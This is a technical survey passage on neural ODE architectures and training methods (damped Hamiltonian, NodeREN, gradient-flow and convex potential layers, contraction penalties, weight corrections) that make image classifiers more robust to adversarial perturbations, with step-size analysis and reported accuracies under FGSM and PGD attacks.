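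None of these tests included an adversarial attack or a robustness certificate. The poster lists adversarial attacks, including FGSM, as future work. As of October 2026, there seemed to be no published results for this network under FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack, and no published certified accuracy. Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks, for the reasons Goodfellow and colleagues gave.

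In 2025, the same group (Zakwan and colleagues) wrote that extending the Hamiltonian design to other neural ODEs, including convolutional ones, is not straightforward, and tested training penalties under attack instead. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) tested a non-Hamiltonian contractive network on MNIST under FGSM.

### Contraction for any choice of weights

The γ loop exists because the condition depends on weights that keep changing. Other designs avoid it by building the condition into the parameters. For networks of the form dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), Zakwan and colleagues (2025) describe a direct method in a remark. Training chooses the off-diagonal entries of W freely, and a formula then makes each diagonal entry negative enough to outweigh its row and column. If the activation slopes lie between m and 1, each diagonal entry must be below

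−(ρ + sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in its row and column) / (2m)

With 64 components, off-diagonal entries of size 0.1 and m = 0.1, for example, this requires every diagonal entry to be below −63. An Euler step of 0.1 would then multiply a change in a fully active component by about −5.3, so this method has the same problem as heavy damping.

Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, propose a more flexible network called NodeREN. Without an external input, its equations are

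dx/dt = Ax + Bw + b₁, with w = σ(Cx + Dw + b₂)

D is strictly lower triangular, so the network can compute the hidden units w in order, each using the ones before it. The activation slopes can range from 0 to 1, which allows both ReLU and tanh. Where the slopes are zero, the linear term Ax still pulls trajectories together, much as κ does in the Hamiltonian design.

The network is contractive if a certain matrix built from A, B, C and D is positive definite. Checking this at every training step would be slow for large networks. Martinelli and colleagues instead start from an arbitrary matrix X and form XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any X. They set the test matrix equal to it and solve for A, B, C and D. The network then stays contractive however ordinary gradient descent changes X, even if training stops early.

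NodeREN contracts in a weighted norm, √(zᵀPz), where the matrix P is also learned. The constant C for ordinary distance is the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If these are 100 and 1, a perturbation can grow tenfold before it decays. The Hamiltonian network has C = 1, so in this respect its guarantee is more useful for a classifier that stops early. A second version of NodeREN limits how strongly the output responds to an external input signal, but a classifier that receives its image as the starting state has no such signal.

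Martinelli and colleagues tested NodeREN on a simulated pendulum rather than on images. They trained it on noisy measurements over 3 seconds and had it predict the motion over 8 seconds. An unrestricted version of the network could become unstable after the training window. The contractive version stayed close to the pendulum's true motion, and its perturbed trajectories converged. They warn that a numerical solver may not preserve contraction, and they recommend work on solvers that do.

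An earlier version did classify, but only points in the plane. In a master's thesis, *Contractive and Robust Deep Neural Network in Continuous Time*, Martinelli (2022) added dimensions to each two-dimensional point by padding it with zeros. The network needed 10 components to reach 100% accuracy on two interlocking half-moons, 16 on two rings, 40 on a checkerboard and 45 on a double spiral. The added dimensions help because exact trajectories of the equation cannot cross, and in two dimensions they soon block one another. The classification experiments included no noise or attacks.

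The thesis also compares two solvers on the pendulum task. Training took 1,264 seconds with forward Euler and 3,762 seconds with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the equation four times per step. The Runge-Kutta method cut the final loss by about 70% and broke down less often.

### Damped networks for physical systems

Most later work on damped Hamiltonian networks models machines and other physical systems. The usual framework is the port-Hamiltonian one, which adds an input term to the damped equation:

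dx/dt = (J − R) ∇H + Gu

Here u is an outside influence such as a motor command, and G determines how it acts on the state. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) makes the learned energy convex, so every trajectory settles at the same equilibrium. This global asymptotic stability is weaker than contraction with C = 1, as the example with growing perturbations showed. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* builds contraction into the architecture, for robots that have to return to a learned movement after a disturbance.

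The closest thing to a formal certificate for a damped Hamiltonian network also comes from this line of work. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, allow an energy with several wells and certify that the state cannot leave a chosen well. Consider a point on the rim, where the energy has a fixed value. Damping removes energy at the rate d = ∇Hᵀ R ∇H, and an input u can add at most ‖Gᵀ∇H‖ ‖u‖. The state therefore cannot cross the rim there as long as

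‖u‖ ≤ d / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖

The smallest value of the right-hand side around the rim is the certified radius for the whole well. Betteti and colleagues applied the method to learned dynamics, including a 12-dimensional model of a small drone.

Their radius limits a force that acts during the run, whereas an attack on an image classifier changes the starting point. The idea might still apply to classifiers. If every state in a well got the same label, any altered image that started inside the well would keep that label, and the network would not have to be contractive. This would require a proof that the well contains all the permitted perturbations of an image and lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, which Betteti and colleagues do not attempt for classifiers.

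## Non-expansive layers from gradient flows, and the step size they need

The matrix J caused much of the trouble in the damped Hamiltonian networks. It made heavy damping necessary, and forward Euler cannot reproduce its rotation without adding length. Setting J to zero and γ to 1, and leaving out the quadratic part of the energy, gives a simpler equation:

dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b)

A need not be square. It turns the state into any number of hidden units, and Aᵀ turns them back into a change of state. To see why this equation is stable, let ψ be a function whose derivative is σ, and add up its values over the hidden units:

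V(x) = Σ ψ((Ax + b)_i)

The gradient of V is Aᵀσ(Ax + b), so the state follows a gradient flow, always moving in the direction in which V falls fastest. V is convex if σ never decreases, as with ReLU and tanh.

The Jacobian is −AᵀDA, where D again holds the activation slopes. None of them is negative, so for any vector v

vᵀ(−AᵀDA)v = −(Av)ᵀD(Av) ≤ 0

This makes the Jacobian negative semidefinite. Because the Jacobian is also symmetric, its logarithmic norm is its largest eigenvalue, which is at most zero. The flow is therefore non-expansive for every A and b, so training can choose both freely. In the form σ(Ax + b), unequal slopes could turn a rotation into stretching, but here the slopes sit between A and its transpose in the Jacobian and cannot make its eigenvalues positive.

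Strict contraction also requires the slopes to stay above some m > 0 and A to have full column rank, meaning that Av = 0 only for v = 0. Distances then shrink at a rate of at least ma², with C = 1, where a is the smallest singular value of A. Without full column rank, some nonzero v has Av = 0, so the states x and x + v move at the same velocity and the gap between them never changes. A cannot have full column rank if there are fewer hidden units than state components.

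ReLU fails the slope condition. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs meets it, but a perturbation may take 69 units of time to halve if a = 1. Non-expansion is the useful guarantee for most of these networks.

### The step-size limit

One forward Euler step gives the layer

x_{k+1} = x_k − h Aᵀσ(Ax_k + b)

Its Jacobian is I − hAᵀDA. Let s be the largest slope of σ and ‖A‖ the ordinary matrix norm of A. The eigenvalues of AᵀDA lie between 0 and s‖A‖², so those of the layer lie between 1 − hs‖A‖² and 1. The norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The layer is therefore non-expansive if the lower end is at least −1, which means

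h s ‖A‖² ≤ 2

ReLU has no derivative at zero, but Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give a proof that does not need one. Let z be the gap between two states and g the gap between the gradients of V at those states. After one step, the squared distance is

‖z − hg‖² = ‖z‖² − 2h zᵀg + h²‖g‖²

The Baillon-Haddad theorem, a standard result on convex functions, gives zᵀg ≥ ‖g‖²/(s‖A‖²). The squared distance therefore changes by at most (h² − 2h/(s‖A‖²))‖g‖², which is zero or negative under the same limit on h.

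In a scalar example with ReLU, A = 2 and b = 0, positive states follow dx/dt = −4x, and the step size limit is h = 0.5. The table shows how one step changes the gap between two positive states.

| Step h | Euler layer multiplies the gap by | Exact equation multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.09 |

With h = 0.4, the states 1 and 1.1 move to −0.6 and −0.66, and the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.06. With h = 0.6, they move to −1.4 and −1.54, and the gap grows to 0.14. A following layer with A = −2 acts on negative states and stretches the gap again. Ten such layers, with the sign of A alternating, multiply the gap by about 29.

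At h = 0.25, the layer maps every positive state to zero. Unlike the exact flow, whose trajectories never merge, a discrete layer can map different states to the same point and so remove a perturbation completely. It then also removes any class information in the same direction.

An ordinary residual layer, x + Bσ(Ax + b), has no step size that guarantees it is non-expansive. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) points out that limiting the Lipschitz constant of the added term to ε only limits the layer's constant to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1 and 50 layers, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 117. The gradient-flow layer avoids this growth because B = −Aᵀ makes the added term pull states together.

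Sherry and colleagues calculate the same limit of 2 for two more accurate solvers, Heun's method and the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluate the equation two and four times per step. All three solvers performed almost equally well in a test on removing noise from photographs, so the extra computation brought little benefit.

### Estimating the norm

The limit depends on ‖A‖, which changes at every training step. Computing it exactly for a large convolution would take too long, so most implementations use power iteration. Starting from a random vector v, each round has two steps:

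1. Compute Aᵀv and rescale it to length 1, which gives u.
2. Compute Au and rescale it to length 1, which gives the new v.

The vector u gradually turns towards the direction that A stretches most, and the length of Au before rescaling approaches ‖A‖. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so u from the previous step is a good starting point. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) run one round per training step and 100 rounds before they evaluate the network.

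Those extra rounds are needed because an unfinished estimate of ‖A‖ is always too low, which allows too long a step. The estimate is the length of Au, which can never exceed ‖A‖ because u has length 1. If a layer uses the longest permitted step and the estimate is 5% too low, hs‖A‖² is 2/0.95², or about 2.22, and the layer may stretch distances by a factor of 1.22. Over the 27 layers of Meunier and colleagues' smallest network, the bound on the total stretch grows to about 200. Even a 1% error raises it to about 2.9. A robustness certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would then be invalid.

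One could instead use an upper bound on ‖A‖, such as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This always keeps the layer non-expansive, but the bound can be many times larger than ‖A‖, and the layer then takes such short steps that it hardly changes its input. Meunier and colleagues chose power iteration because a loose bound would limit what the layer can express.

### The convex potential layer

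Meunier and colleagues build the longest permitted step into the formula. For activation slopes of at most 1, their convex potential layer is

x_{k+1} = x_k − (2/‖A‖²) Aᵀσ(Ax_k + b)

The step size adjusts with A, so it stays within the limit however training changes A. With ReLU, multiplying A and b by the same positive number leaves the layer unchanged, so the overall size of the weights does not affect its stability.

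A step this long can reflect states instead of shrinking the distances between them. If A has a single row and b = 0, a ReLU layer reflects the states on one side of a plane to the other side and leaves the rest unchanged. It exactly preserves the distance between any two states that start on the same side. This helps a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which needs to keep most of the distance between classes.

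Meunier and colleagues derived the layer from a more general equation, which adds a skew-symmetric linear term Bx to the gradient flow. The exact flow is still non-expansive, but a forward Euler step for Bx increases the distance between two states unless B maps their difference to zero. They therefore proposed a separate midpoint-rule step for this term, which multiplies the state by (I − B/2)⁻¹(I + B/2). This matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves distances. Other researchers had already built classifiers from such orthogonal layers, so Meunier and colleagues focused on the gradient part.

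They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. To keep the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier at 1, they added channels by padding with zeros and used only non-expansive operations to reduce the dimension. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 75.6% for the smallest network and 78.5% for the largest, which had 135 layers and took more than seven times as long to train. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 47.8%.

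Under a ten-step PGD attack with l2 perturbations of size 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the smallest network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a ten-layer network made of orthogonal convolutions. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was about 10 points at size 0.6. Certified accuracies were much closer, and Meunier and colleagues suggest that their networks' true Lipschitz constant may be below 1, which would make the certificates too cautious. All the competing networks also had a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the experiments compare ways of imposing that constraint but don't measure how much robustness it adds to an ordinary ResNet.

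### Offsetting expansion with contraction

Making every layer non-expansive is sufficient but not necessary, because later contraction can offset earlier expansion. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical systems' based neural networks*, turn this into a budget. If distances grow at a rate of at most r for a time t₁ and then shrink at a rate of at least ρ for a time t₂, the whole block is non-expansive if

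r t₁ ≤ ρ t₂

The weight matrices are orthogonal and the activation has slopes between 1/2 and 1, so r = 1 and ρ = 1/2. Each unit of expansion must therefore be followed by two units of contraction.

For Euler steps, Celledoni and colleagues bound the effect of a contractive step of length h₁ by √(1 − h₁ + h₁²) and that of an expansive step of length h₂ by 1 + h₂, and require the product of these bounds to be at most 1. The largest permitted h₂ is about 0.15, at h₁ = 0.5. Splitting each step into two halves raises this maximum to about 0.31, at h₁ = 1. Training can adjust both lengths, and the program moves them back into the permitted range after every update.

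This rule is stricter than necessary. The Jacobian of the contractive step is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₁/2. At h₁ = 0.5, the step therefore shrinks every distance by at least 25%, but the bound in the rule guarantees only 13%. A 25% reduction permits an expansive step of 1/3, more than twice what the rule allows.

To see whether expansion helps, Celledoni and colleagues trained 100 ten-layer networks with both expansive and contractive steps, and 100 with only contractive steps, to classify points in the plane. Median accuracy was 98% for the mixed networks and 97.3% for the contractive ones. The main difference was in total running time T, which had a median of 1.84 for the mixed networks and 19.82 for the contractive ones. Allowing some expansion made this small problem easier but barely changed accuracy.

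Celledoni and colleagues also compared the mixed design on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet that had the same sequence of layers but about twice as many parameters. They trained both with a hinge loss, which penalises any image whose margin is below a chosen value, and attacked them with ten-step l2 PGD on 1,024 test images. The constrained networks were more robust than the ResNet at all three margin values tried, although they show this only in a plot. Setting the margin too high reduced accuracy, as expected with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Without the weight constraints, and with a cross-entropy loss, the same architecture reached nearly 90% accuracy on clean images.

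The guarantee in this experiment has two gaps. The budget requires exactly orthogonal convolutions, but the training penalty only pushes them towards orthogonality. The layers that add channels could also scale up their inputs, which can cancel a contraction elsewhere. Celledoni and colleagues say the blocks usually shrink distances enough to keep the whole network's Lipschitz constant at 1 anyway. Leaving those layers unconstrained made the results less sensitive to the choice of margin.

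### A comparison with adversarial training

Sherry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test is more informative because it includes an adversarially trained network. Their non-expansive classifier has three groups of five gradient-flow blocks, with pooling and channel-adding layers between them. The comparison ResNet uses blocks of the form x + Bσ(Ax + b), where B is unconstrained. Setting B = −Aᵀ gives the non-expansive network, so the ResNet is at least as expressive. The ResNet has about 497,000 parameters, and the non-expansive network has about 255,000.

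Sherry and colleagues respect the step limit by splitting the block's step h into N equal parts, where N is hs‖A‖²/2 rounded up, instead of shrinking weights that have grown too large. For example, if h = 1, s = 1 and ‖A‖ = 3, then hs‖A‖²/2 = 4.5, so the block takes five steps of 0.2. The network gets deeper as its weights grow, but the number of parameters stays the same.

Sherry and colleagues trained all the networks with a hinge loss. The adversarially trained ResNet was trained on images altered by a seven-step PGD attack with an l2 size of 0.5. They tested the networks with a 100-step l2 PGD attack and averaged the accuracy over a range of attack sizes.

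| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 90.2 | 14.2 |
| Non-expansive network | 84.2 | 23.4 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 90.1 | 30.4 |

The non-expansive network achieved a little over half of the robustness gain from adversarial training without training on any attacked images. It also took less computation to train, since adversarial training's seven attack steps per batch multiply the usual computation by about eight, and a round of power iteration adds little. But it lost 6 points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training lost almost none.

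Sherry and colleagues note that as the attack grew, accuracy fell at nearly the same rate in both robust networks and far faster in the ordinary ResNet. They argue that a 6.9-point difference in clean accuracy explains almost all of the 7-point gap under attack, but their accuracy figures give a difference of 5.9 points, which explains somewhat less. The design also causes the lower clean accuracy, so subtracting the difference does not make the two methods equally good.

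Neither this study nor that of Celledoni and colleagues tested its classifiers with AutoAttack, so the accuracies under attack may be too high. Even so, a 100-step attack with full access to the network is a much better test than the random noise used on the contractive Hamiltonian networks. The result suggests that a network can become more robust without guaranteed exponential decay. Sherry and colleagues used a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01, which can guarantee only very slow contraction.

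Murari and Sherry, in *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, list as open problems the loss of clean accuracy and the difficulty of scaling up these networks and their training. They also describe an extension of the approach to graph networks, where Euclidean distance no longer measures the size of an attack well. Non-expansion protects a label only if the margin is large enough, although De Marinis and colleagues describe the non-expansive networks of Celledoni, Sherry and colleagues as robust to adversarial attacks by construction.

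### Implicit Euler

There is a solver for which the step can be as long as one likes. The implicit, or backward, Euler method evaluates the equation at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

x_{k+1} = x_k − h Aᵀσ(Ax_{k+1} + b)

The new state appears on both sides, so the computer has to solve an equation at every layer. To see that the layer is non-expansive, let z be the gap after the step and g the gap between the gradients there. The gap before the step was z + hg, and

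‖z + hg‖² = ‖z‖² + 2h zᵀg + h²‖g‖²

Convexity makes zᵀg at least zero, so the gap after the step is no larger than the gap before it, however large h and ‖A‖ are. In the scalar example with h = 0.6, the implicit layer multiplies the gap by 1/(1 + 2.4), or about 0.29, while forward Euler multiplies it by −1.4.

The same argument works for any non-expansive equation, including the damped Hamiltonian ones. At γ = 25 and h = 0.1, the forward Euler layer in the earlier two-component example stretched a perturbation by a factor of about 1.5. An implicit layer would shrink it to about 0.29 times its original size. However, implicit Euler also shrinks a pure rotation at every step, so an undamped Hamiltonian network would lose energy.

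The main drawback is having to solve the equation. The simplest method is to insert a guess for x_{k+1} on the right-hand side, compute a new guess and repeat. This is only guaranteed to converge if hs‖A‖² is below 1, half the limit for forward Euler, so a longer step requires a more elaborate method. Sherry and colleagues point out that the problem gets harder as the condition number of A rises. Stopping early also weakens the guarantee of non-expansiveness, since the proof assumes an exact solution. Meunier and colleagues tried implicit gradient-flow layers, but found that training took too long and the preliminary results were uncompetitive.

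Mingjie Li, Lingshen He and Zhouchen Lin had proposed implicit Euler as a defence for residual networks in general in 2020. According to De Marinis and colleagues, Li and colleagues reasoned that a ResNet is an explicit Euler scheme and that implicit schemes are more stable, so using one should make the network more robust. De Marinis and colleagues describe the resulting model as more robust, but Meunier and colleagues note that it came without a provable guarantee.

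The reasoning has a gap, because an ordinary ResNet need not be a discretization of a non-expansive equation. For dx/dt = x and h = 0.5, the exact solution multiplies a perturbation by 1.65 over one step, forward Euler by 1.5, and implicit Euler, the more stable solver, by 2. Implicit Euler is guaranteed to keep perturbations from growing only when the equation is already non-expansive.

*IM-BERT* (2025) applies the idea to the language model BERT, with a similar argument. It describes implicit Euler as stable at any step size on the standard test equation dx/dt = λx. This is true if λ has a negative real part, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that.

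According to Meunier and colleagues, the 2020 proposal also relied on the solver making gradient-based attacks harder to compute. If so, some of the measured robustness could come from gradient masking. Testing the 2020 network with stronger attacks, including ones that need no gradients, could settle this, but it is unclear whether anyone has done so.

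## Adding contraction during training

The Hamiltonian and gradient-flow networks get their stability from a special formula for f. Changes to training can also make an ordinary neural ODE, such as dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), more contractive. Researchers have penalized expansion in the training loss and corrected the weights directly.

### Penalising expansion at sampled states

During training, each image passes through a series of states, one per Euler layer. In their 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues propose a penalty at each of these states:

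max(0, ρ + 2μ)

Here μ is the logarithmic norm of f's Jacobian at that state, and ρ is the desired contraction rate. With ρ = 2, the penalty is zero if nearby distances shrink at a rate of at least 1; otherwise, it rises with μ. The training loss is the classification loss plus a chosen multiple of the penalties summed over all images and layers.

A penalty at sampled states does not guarantee contraction at other states. In the earlier equation dx/dt = x − x³, the Jacobian is 1 − 3x². If every training image starts more than 0.82 away from zero, each state moves towards 1 or −1, and with ρ = 2 the penalty stays zero. Near x = 0, however, distances still grow at a rate of about 1. No training image enters this region, but it contains the boundary between the two classes, and attacks move images towards that boundary.

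Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is weaker than contraction but note that it restricts the network less. In the example, the two classes can still move apart, whereas fully contractive dynamics would pull them together. They also argue that because f is smooth, contraction at a sampled state extends to some neighbourhood of it. However, that neighbourhood may be smaller than the attack, and training can leave the penalty above zero where this improves classification.

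The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a Jacobian and an eigenvalue for every image at every layer. A state with eight channels of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 components, so each Jacobian would have about 39 million entries.

### A cheaper condition on the weights

For dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the Jacobian is DA, where D contains the activation slopes. Zakwan and colleagues avoid computing it by using Gershgorin's disc theorem, which locates a matrix's eigenvalues from the sizes of its entries. The theorem implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

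They apply this to the matrix −ρI − (DA + AᵀD), which must be positive definite for the network to pass their contraction test. Their direct method for building contraction into the weights therefore requires each diagonal entry of A to be below −(ρ + S)/(2m), where S is the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in that entry's row and column, and m is the smallest slope.

The condition does not involve the state, so a network that meets it is contractive everywhere. Like the l-infinity test, it is stricter than contraction requires, because absolute values cannot cancel. Zakwan and colleagues penalize violations during training, which makes the network more likely to meet the condition but does not guarantee it.

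A convolution is also a linear map, so one could write it as a very large matrix A and check each row. Zakwan and colleagues instead use a result from earlier work on stable networks to compute the necessary quantities directly from the filters. For 3 by 3 filters that preserve the image size, each diagonal entry of A for channel d is the centre weight of the filter from channel d to itself. The absolute values of the other entries in a row or column sum to at most the total absolute weight of the filters into or out of that channel. There is then one inequality per channel, or eight for their MNIST network, and the penalty depends on only 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 filter weights.

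### Results with the filter penalty

Zakwan and colleagues tested the filter version on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each network had an input convolution, a convolutional neural ODE and a linear output layer. The neural ODE ran until T = 0.1 in ten Euler steps, with activation slopes between 0.1 and 1 and ρ = 2. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, using different random seeds.

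The table shows the mean accuracy in per cent and, except for the clean images, the standard deviation over the ten networks. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the attack sizes are in the l-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean | Gaussian noise | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 98 | 45 ± 21 | 42 ± 9 | 91 ± 3 | 63 ± 12 | 36 ± 11 |
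| MNIST | Yes | 98 | 79 ± 8 | 68 ± 4 | 95 ± 0.4 | 86 ± 2 | 66 ± 4 |
| FashionMNIST | No | 88 | 47 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 62 ± 1 | 29 ± 1 | 11 ± 1 |
| FashionMNIST | Yes | 88 | 72 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 71 ± 1 | 47 ± 3 | 26 ± 2 |

The penalty improved accuracy under every perturbation without visibly reducing it on clean images. This is a better tradeoff than the contractive Hamiltonian network achieved in 2022, and this time the tests included attacks. But the attacks are small, since 0.03 is less than eight grey levels out of 255. Even at that size, the penalised network still misclassifies about three in four attacked FashionMNIST images.

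Networks with larger filters, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, gave similar results, reaching 67% and 69% on MNIST under PGD of size 0.03. Zakwan and colleagues appear to have compared them with the same ordinary 3 by 3 networks as before, so this experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the filter size.

### How much of the gain comes from contraction?

To meet the penalty's target, the neural ODE has to shrink perturbations by only 10% to 18%. Under the paper's definition of the contraction rate, with ρ = 2 and T = 0.1, a perturbation shrinks to at most e^(−0.2), or 82%, of its original size. The paper's matrix test guarantees only half that rate, so up to e^(−0.1), or 90%, can remain.

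If nothing else changed, an attack of size 0.03 on the penalised network would then do about as much damage as one of size 0.025 to 0.027 does to the ordinary network. Interpolating between the ordinary network's MNIST results gives an accuracy of 44% to 51% for attacks of that size. The penalised network reached 66%, so something else must have contributed.

The trained networks may contract more than they have to. With a minimum slope of 0.1 and ρ = 2, the condition requires every centre weight to be below −10, even if all the other weights are zero. In that simplest case, a component with slope 0.1 has shrunk by 10% at T = 0.1, but a component with slope 1 has shrunk by 63%. This uneven contraction can move the decision boundary, which may help or hurt the classifier. Zakwan and colleagues do not report whether the trained networks met the condition or how much they shrank perturbations.

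The penalty may also work for a reason unrelated to contraction. It includes the sum of the absolute filter weights, which is ordinary l1 regularisation, a common way to keep networks simple. A comparison with networks trained with only that part would have helped separate the two effects. Reporting the norms of the input and output layers would also have helped, because the penalty doesn't constrain those layers and they could have cancelled the contraction or added to the robustness.

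Zakwan and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.1 to 15, and average accuracy on clean, noisy and FGSM-attacked MNIST images barely changed. Over that range, the shrinkage required by the matrix test at T = 0.1 rises from 0.5% to 53%. If contraction at rate ρ were what made the networks robust, one would expect that increase to affect accuracy noticeably.

Changing ρ may have had little effect because it enters the penalty as an added constant. As long as a channel violates the condition, a larger ρ raises the penalty but leaves its gradient unchanged, so training proceeds as before. Another possibility is that all the networks met the condition with room to spare. Changing the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 50 also had little effect.

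The ordinary networks also look poorly trained. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their MNIST accuracy averaged 65% but varied by 23 points from seed to seed. The optimiser, Adam, started with a learning rate of 0.05, fifty times its usual default. The penalty may have helped partly by steadying the training, and a lower learning rate might have had some of the same effect.

### The transfer test

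Zakwan and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. They built adversarial MNIST images using the ordinary network and tested the penalised one on them. If the penalised network's gradients were badly misleading, these transferred images should do more harm than a direct attack, but they did much less. With PGD of size 0.03, accuracy was 89.3% on the transferred images and 64.9% under direct attack.

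This is decent evidence against severe masking, and so is the network's design. No activation slope falls below 0.1, so gradients cannot vanish inside the activations, and the fixed Euler steps rule out masking by an adaptive solver. Zakwan and colleagues conclude that the robustness does not come from masked gradients.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. A transferred attack is easy to outperform, so the result shows only that the direct attack is stronger than the transferred one. The direct attack could still be far from the worst perturbation. PGD with many restarts or a gradient-free attack, such as SPSA or Square Attack, would be more informative. Zakwan and colleagues do not state how many PGD steps they used.

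### Shifting the weights by a multiple of the identity

Correcting A directly can enforce a condition that a penalty only encourages. In *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, which first appeared in 2024, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues check after every training step whether the equation is non-expansive for the worst-case activation slopes. If it isn't, they subtract a small multiple of the identity matrix from A and repeat until it is.

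Subtracting cI from A subtracts cD from the Jacobian DA. This lowers the logarithmic norm by c where every slope is 1, but by only 0.1c where every slope is 0.1, the minimum in the experiments. Removing a small expansion can therefore require a large c.

The MNIST tests used a state of 64 components, T = 1 and Euler steps of 0.05. The next table compares the method with normal training, a gradient-flow network and SODEF, a neural ODE designed to have Lyapunov-stable equilibria. It lists accuracy in per cent under FGSM attacks at three l-infinity perturbation sizes.

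| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.02 | FGSM, 0.04 | FGSM, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 89.3 | 65.6 | 34.3 |
| Identity shift | 96.8 | 91.9 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| SODEF | 97.1 | 89.3 | 67.2 | 38.9 |
| Gradient flow | 93.2 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 35.7 |

The identity shift raised accuracy under the largest attack by 23 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.3 points. The gradient flow is also non-expansive, but it was hardly more robust than the ordinary network. Even in this simple experiment, a non-expansive flow map was evidently not enough to make the network robust.

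As the Euler step grew from 0.01 to 0.33, the shifted network's accuracy under the largest attack rose from 58.8% to 63.5%, while its clean accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.7%. The rise is unexpected because coarser steps approximate the contractive equation less well, which should in theory make the network less robust. Guglielmi and colleagues suggest that the contractive behaviour weakens at a step of about 0.33, but this is consistent only with the lower clean accuracy, not with the higher accuracy under attack.

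### The smallest sufficient correction

Subtracting a multiple of the identity changes every direction in the state space, although often only a few of them expand. The matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has a logarithmic norm of 4. If all slopes are 1, lowering the norm to 1 with an identity shift requires subtracting 3 from both diagonal entries. Subtracting 1.5 from all four entries also lowers the norm to 1, but with a smaller total change, because it affects only the expanding direction (1, 1). The advantage grows with the size of the matrix. With 64 components and a single expanding direction, the identity shift is eight times as large as necessary.

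In their 2025 paper on minimal weight perturbation, De Marinis and colleagues look for the smallest change Δ that makes the worst-case logarithmic norm of D(A + Δ) equal to a chosen δ. They measure Δ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To find Δ, they write it as εE, where ε is the size of the change and E, which has norm 1, is its direction.

The inner iteration keeps ε fixed and improves E:

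1. Find the slopes D that make the logarithmic norm of D(A + εE) largest.
2. Take every eigenvalue of that matrix's symmetric part that exceeds δ, and add up the squares of the excesses.
3. Move E a little in the direction that reduces this sum fastest, and rescale it to norm 1.
4. Repeat until the sum stops falling.

If the sum is still positive, ε was too small. The outer iteration then increases ε by Newton's method, using the rate at which the sum falls as ε grows, and reruns the inner iteration. Each round roughly halves the distance to the right ε.

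Step 1 is hard because there are so many combinations of slopes. De Marinis and colleagues start from the previous combination and set each slope to 1 if raising it would increase the top eigenvalue, and to the minimum m otherwise. They repeat this until nothing changes, which took at most 20 rounds in their experiments. The result may be only a local maximum. In their example with three components, two combinations met this stopping condition at the same time, and the algorithm kept the first until it no longer met the condition. The true worst case can therefore be above δ, and a formal guarantee would need a proven upper bound.

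Training takes about twice as long as usual, because De Marinis and colleagues retrain the surrounding layers after the correction, as in their approximation paper. A stays fixed during retraining, so the limit on the flow map still holds. The correction takes a few seconds for a 64 by 64 matrix and a few minutes for a 1,000 by 1,000 one. They also tried a version that takes less computation and changes only the diagonal of A.

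### Why δ stays positive

De Marinis and colleagues leave δ positive to protect clean accuracy. With T = 1, δ = 1 lets the flow map stretch distances by a factor of up to 2.7, and δ = 2 by up to 7.4.

In an earlier version of their experiments, lowering δ reduced accuracy on clean MNIST images. The corrected classifier scored 95.1% with δ = 2, 90.4% with δ = 1 and 77.8% with δ = 0, compared with 96.8% after normal training. Under FGSM attacks of size 0.10, it scored 48.2%, 56.3% and 53.2% for the same values of δ, and the normally trained classifier scored 26.8%. Lowering δ from 1 to 0 therefore reduced accuracy both with and without an attack.

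This does not show that non-expansion itself must reduce accuracy this much. The identity shift in the 2024 experiments also made the flow map non-expansive, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. In De Marinis and colleagues' approximation paper, the corrected network with δ = 0 still reached 96.8%. The version that fell to 77.8% appears to have also limited the norms of both outer layers to 1, so small margins combined with too low a loss temperature may again explain part of the drop.

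### Results on four datasets

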